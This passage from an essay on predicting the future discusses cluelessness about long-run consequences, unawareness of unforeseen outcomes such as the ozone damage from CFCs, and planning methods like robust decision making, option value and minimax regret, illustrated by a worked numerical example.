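Some people respond to these limits by giving up on forecasts. Bostrom discusses a paper on nanotechnology by Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who call the issue of predictability "irrelevant". They think that preparing for the future requires knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions that can adapt quickly, but not accurate prediction.

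Bostrom replies that each of these also depends on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and attention to the present helps only if the present is a guide to the future. Building an institution that can adapt requires some idea of what it will have to adapt to. For example, a country that expects floods may build higher walls, while one that expects shortages may store grain.

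Bostrom adds that predictability comes in degrees. Even if we can't say what will happen, we may be able to rule something out or call one outcome more likely than another. The more distant future is also sometimes easier to predict than the near future. We may not know where a traveler will be an hour into her journey, but know that after five hours she will be at her destination. He thinks humanity's very distant future may be relatively easy to predict, because it depends largely on cosmology.

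He is right that nobody can prepare without making some predictions. But Crow and Sarewitz deny only the need for *accurate* prediction, and many preparations need very little accuracy. A government can store grain without knowing whether a drought, a war or a volcano will cause the next shortage. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much effort to spend on improving forecasts. Bostrom thinks flexible plans are only part of the answer, because people may be able to avoid some traps only if they foresee them.

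His example of the traveler is less helpful for predicting the year 2300. We can predict her arrival because we know where she is going, but nobody knows where civilization is going. Astronomers can say a lot about the Sun in five billion years, and economists can say something about growth next year. Most trends can't be reliably extended three centuries, and cosmology settles little about a time so near.

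### Are we clueless about what our actions will do?

Even someone with excellent forecasts would miss most of the consequences of what they do. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman uses this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the bandit's mercy is one cause of millions of deaths that he had no way of foreseeing.

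Cluelessness is the lack of any adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences will be better or worse than those of the alternatives. It affects even everyday acts. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when she and her helper meet other people, who are then delayed or hurried along in turn. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different person is then born, lives a different life and has different descendants.

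Greaves argues that these effects do not fade over time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects cancel out only partly, like the steps of a random walk. If *n* independent effects each add or remove 1 unit of value with equal probability, the average size of their total is about 0.8 × √*n*, which is 8 units for 100 effects and 80 for 10,000. If helping the old lady is worth 1 unit in itself and has 10,000 later effects of this kind, the chance that helping turns out better than not helping is only about 50.4 percent.

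Greaves nevertheless thinks people should help. Helping might lead to a future tyrant, but so might walking past, and there is no reason to think either is more likely to. The unforeseeable effects therefore don't change the difference in expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities), and helping is still better by 1 unit. Greaves calls such cases *simple* cluelessness and doesn't consider them a problem.

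Lenman objects to the principle of treating two possibilities as equally likely just because we have no evidence either way. This can lead to contradictions. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single color, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one in ten if we divide them into red and nine other colors. Greaves replies that the principle is much less troublesome than Lenman thinks. A simple case also has an obvious way to divide the possibilities, because every story in which helping leads to the worse result has a mirror image in which walking past does.

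Cowen, the economist who wrote about stagnation, replied differently in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He thought that uncertainty about the distant future seems overwhelming mainly when we compare it with small benefits. The random walk supports him up to a point. An act with 10,000 later effects has an 84 percent chance of turning out better if its foreseeable benefit is 100 units, and a 99.9 percent chance if the benefit is 300. But Greaves denies that cancellation solves the problem, even for large benefits. With 100 million later effects, the chance for a benefit of 100 units falls to 50.4 percent. Cowen's advice to pursue large, clear benefits still makes sense in simple cases because they have higher expected value, not because they are sure to turn out well.

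In *complex* cases, we have some reasons to expect an act's distant effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that prevents child deaths. Saving these children may increase future populations, because they may grow up to have children, or reduce them, because parents whose children survive may have fewer. A larger population might produce more ideas, but it might also put more pressure on resources. We can't ignore these possible effects, because they aren't offset by equally likely opposite ones.

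Most policies on technology are complex in this sense. Slowing AI might give researchers time to make it safer, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Faster growth might help a society afford protection against disasters, or it might bring dangerous inventions sooner.

Suppose a policy would save 10 lives now, and reasonable estimates of its average later effect range from 100 lives lost to 100 saved. The total then ranges from 90 lost to 110 saved. Someone who can justify one best guess within that range can still compare the policy with doing nothing. If every choice of a number would be arbitrary, the policy is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor exactly as good. Saving one more life now would break an exact tie, but here it would only shift the range to 89 lost to 111 saved.

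*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. One reason for concern is that few acts are perfectly symmetrical. For example, helping strangers may make other people slightly more helpful, which gives us at least a weak reason to expect some later effects more than others.

Lenman thinks that people should usually act for reasons other than an act's total consequences, such as loyalty, honesty or concern for the people in front of them. Greaves explores several responses to complex cases but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Baum and colleagues list five priorities that someone who values all welfare equally might have, including preventing extinction and speeding up technology. The fifth is to improve life in the near term, partly because people may not understand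 the long-run effects of their decisions well enough to be guided by them. This priority makes sense for someone who gives extra weight to people alive today. But preventing child deaths also improves life in the near term, so the priority doesn't help someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In all these cases, people at least have the relevant outcomes in mind. Unawareness is the failure to think of a possible outcome. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants for refrigerators. Unlike other coolants of the time, CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody asked whether they might destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that they could.

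Standard decision theory starts with a list of possible outcomes, and the one that mattered most wasn't on Midgley's list, so he could not have avoided this mistake by estimating probabilities more carefully. Stopping research in 1930 would not have prevented the damage, because the damage came from decades of using a product that already existed. Trying to keep the world as it is can also have consequences that nobody has imagined.

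In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson study how people should change their beliefs when they become aware of a new possibility. Some theorists had proposed that the relative odds of the old possibilities should stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson give an example in which this seems wrong. You see your partner, who said she was working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. This adds a third explanation and also makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, because friends might well plan a party together.

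A new possibility can therefore change the ranking of the old ones, so people can't account for unawareness just by reserving some probability for "something else" and leaving their other estimates unchanged. But Steele and Stefánsson also point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people can learn to recognize when surprises are likely. Someone introducing a new chemical worldwide has more reason to expect a surprise than someone opening another bakery.

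DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws the much more radical conclusion that the aim of doing the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times gives people no reason to prefer one strategy to another. People with this aim would need to compare strategies by what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value, which also covers outcomes they can't conceive of. He argues that nobody can make this comparison, and that intuition isn't precise enough to replace it.

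One reply is that unknown good effects and unknown bad effects should balance, as they do in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect an exact balance, because each consideration people discover should also change what they expect of those they haven't discovered. Another reply is that if total consequences can't guide us, we lose nothing by doing whatever we would have done anyway. That is true of total consequences, but someone who has given up much of their income or broken a promise for the sake of the distant future has lost something by other standards, and may have had no good reason to do so.

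On DiGiovanni's view, people can still have reasons to be honest and compassionate, and to care about those close to them. The argument is less troubling for a government that plans for the next two or three generations, because such a government has far fewer consequences to consider. The debate is still open, and in *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited essays in response to DiGiovanni's work and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive criticism.

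### Choosing without a reliable forecast

Planners have to act before philosophers agree, so they have developed ways to rely less on forecasts. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes one called robust decision making. Planners traditionally agree on a forecast and then look for the best policy. In robust decision making, they start with a policy and use a computer to test it in thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and test it again. They want a policy that works acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

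For example, the US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. Experts disagreed about how climate change would affect the river, but the planners could still identify how low the average flow would have to fall, and how severe a drought would have to be, before the region ran short of water. They could then watch for those conditions.

The University of Turku blog post *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* makes a similar case for science. It recommends mapping scenarios that differ in how much science might change, without predicting particular discoveries. Funders can also judge an experiment without knowing its result. For example, they don't need to know whether fusion power will be commercially useful to see that a good experiment could help answer that question.

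Planners can also keep their options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth delaying a decision that can't be reversed if people will learn something in the meantime. Suppose a government is considering a technology that it could never withdraw. The technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or a harm of 80, so approving it now has an expected value of 10. If the government waits ten years, the possible benefit falls to 90, but the government learns whether the technology is harmful and can reject it if so. Waiting is then worth 45. If the government learns nothing in that time, approving the technology after the wait is worth only 5.

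Waiting has another drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. This is Collingridge's dilemma. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, when AI models were too weak to reveal much about their dangers, illustrates its first half.

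CFCs illustrate the whole dilemma. In 1928 Midgley's employers could have dropped them at almost no cost, but had no reason to. By 1974 they were in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world. Governments took another 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which limited their production, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about the 2060s. But the treaty worked, largely because chemical companies could make substitutes. A technology already in wide use is therefore easier to control when people have alternatives.

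Collingridge concluded that people should prefer technologies that let them find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. His advice resembles Popper's "piecemeal social engineering". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper wanted reformers to pursue one specific goal at a time, so that they could notice unintended harm and correct it. He also thought they should reduce known suffering before trying to build an ideal society.

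This is good advice when mistakes are small enough to survive. It is much less useful against a first mistake that kills most people, or an institution that makes itself permanent, because nobody may be able to correct either. Trial and error also takes time. If several generations of AI models appeared within a year, a government that reviewed its policy every five years would always be responding to models that were long out of date.

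### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A government is considering three policies for spending a fund. *Growth first* spends it on roads, schools and research. *Preparedness first* spends it on food reserves, disease monitoring and controls on dangerous technology. The *mixed* policy splits the money. The government scores how well each policy would do in four futures and gives each future a probability.

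| Policy | Slow growth (50%) | Plateau (20%) | Acceleration (20%) | Collapse (10%) | Expected value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth first | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| Preparedness first | 50 | 55 | 70 | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| Mixed | 80 | 65 | 65 | 35 | 69.5 | 25 |

The growth-first policy has the highest expected value of the three, at 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 72. Regret is how much worse a policy does in some future than the best policy for that future. In a collapse, the growth-first policy scores 0 and the preparedness-first policy scores 60, so the regret for growth-first is 60. The mixed policy is never more than 25 points behind the best policy, so its greatest regret is the smallest of the three.

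Choosing a policy by expected value depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If the chance of collapse were 15 percent and the chance of slow growth 45 percent, the mixed policy would have the highest expected value, with 67.25 points to 67. Comparing policies by their greatest regret avoids this problem by ignoring probabilities, so it gives a very unlikely future as much weight as a likely one.

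Greatest regret also depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose someone proposes spending the whole fund on underground shelters, which would score 10, 20, 30 and 100 in the four futures. This is a terrible policy unless there is a collapse, and neither method would choose it. But it raises the best possible score in a collapse to 100, so the greatest regret of the mixed policy rises from 25 to 65. The greatest regret of preparedness first stays at 50, so the government would switch to it from the mixed policy because of a proposal it had no intention of adopting.

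The greatest danger is that the table leaves out the future that matters most. Suppose it should have had a fifth column with a 1 percent probability, and the other probabilities were slightly lower to make room. This future might be a research accident of a kind nobody has imagined, in which growth first would lose 1,000 points, the mixed policy 300 and preparedness first none. Or a future government could turn the monitoring system into a means of permanent control, in which case preparedness first would lose 1,000 points, the mixed policy 300 and growth first none.

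| Missing future | Highest expected value | Smallest greatest regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Growth first | Mixed |
| Research accident | Mixed | Preparedness first |
| Permanent control | Growth first | Growth first |

A single missing column can change the choice under either method, and different columns change it in different directions. People can add an accident or a dictatorship to the table once someone has thought of it, but not a future that hasn't occurred to anyone. Expected value in effect gives such a future a probability of zero, and greatest regret leaves it out of the comparison, however bad it would be. A column labeled "something else" would be a useful reminder, but nobody would know what scores to put in it.

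Robust decision making has the same weakness on a larger scale. Ten thousand simulations may all vary the same few assumptions, and a model of a river won't include an invention that makes fresh water almost free unless somebody thinks of it. Analysts can reduce the problem by asking outsiders to look for ways a plan could fail and by designing the plan so people can change it later.

Keeping options open depends least on having a complete table, because people can use money, spare capacity or the right to cancel a project against dangers they never imagined. But they must notice the danger in time and have kept the options they need. A grain reserve, for example, would not have protected the ozone layer. A sensitive detector helped people notice the danger from CFCs. The scientist James Lovelock had invented it in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected them. In the early 1970s he used it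 to measure CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. He saw no danger in what he found, but his measurements led Rowland to ask what eventually happened to the gases.
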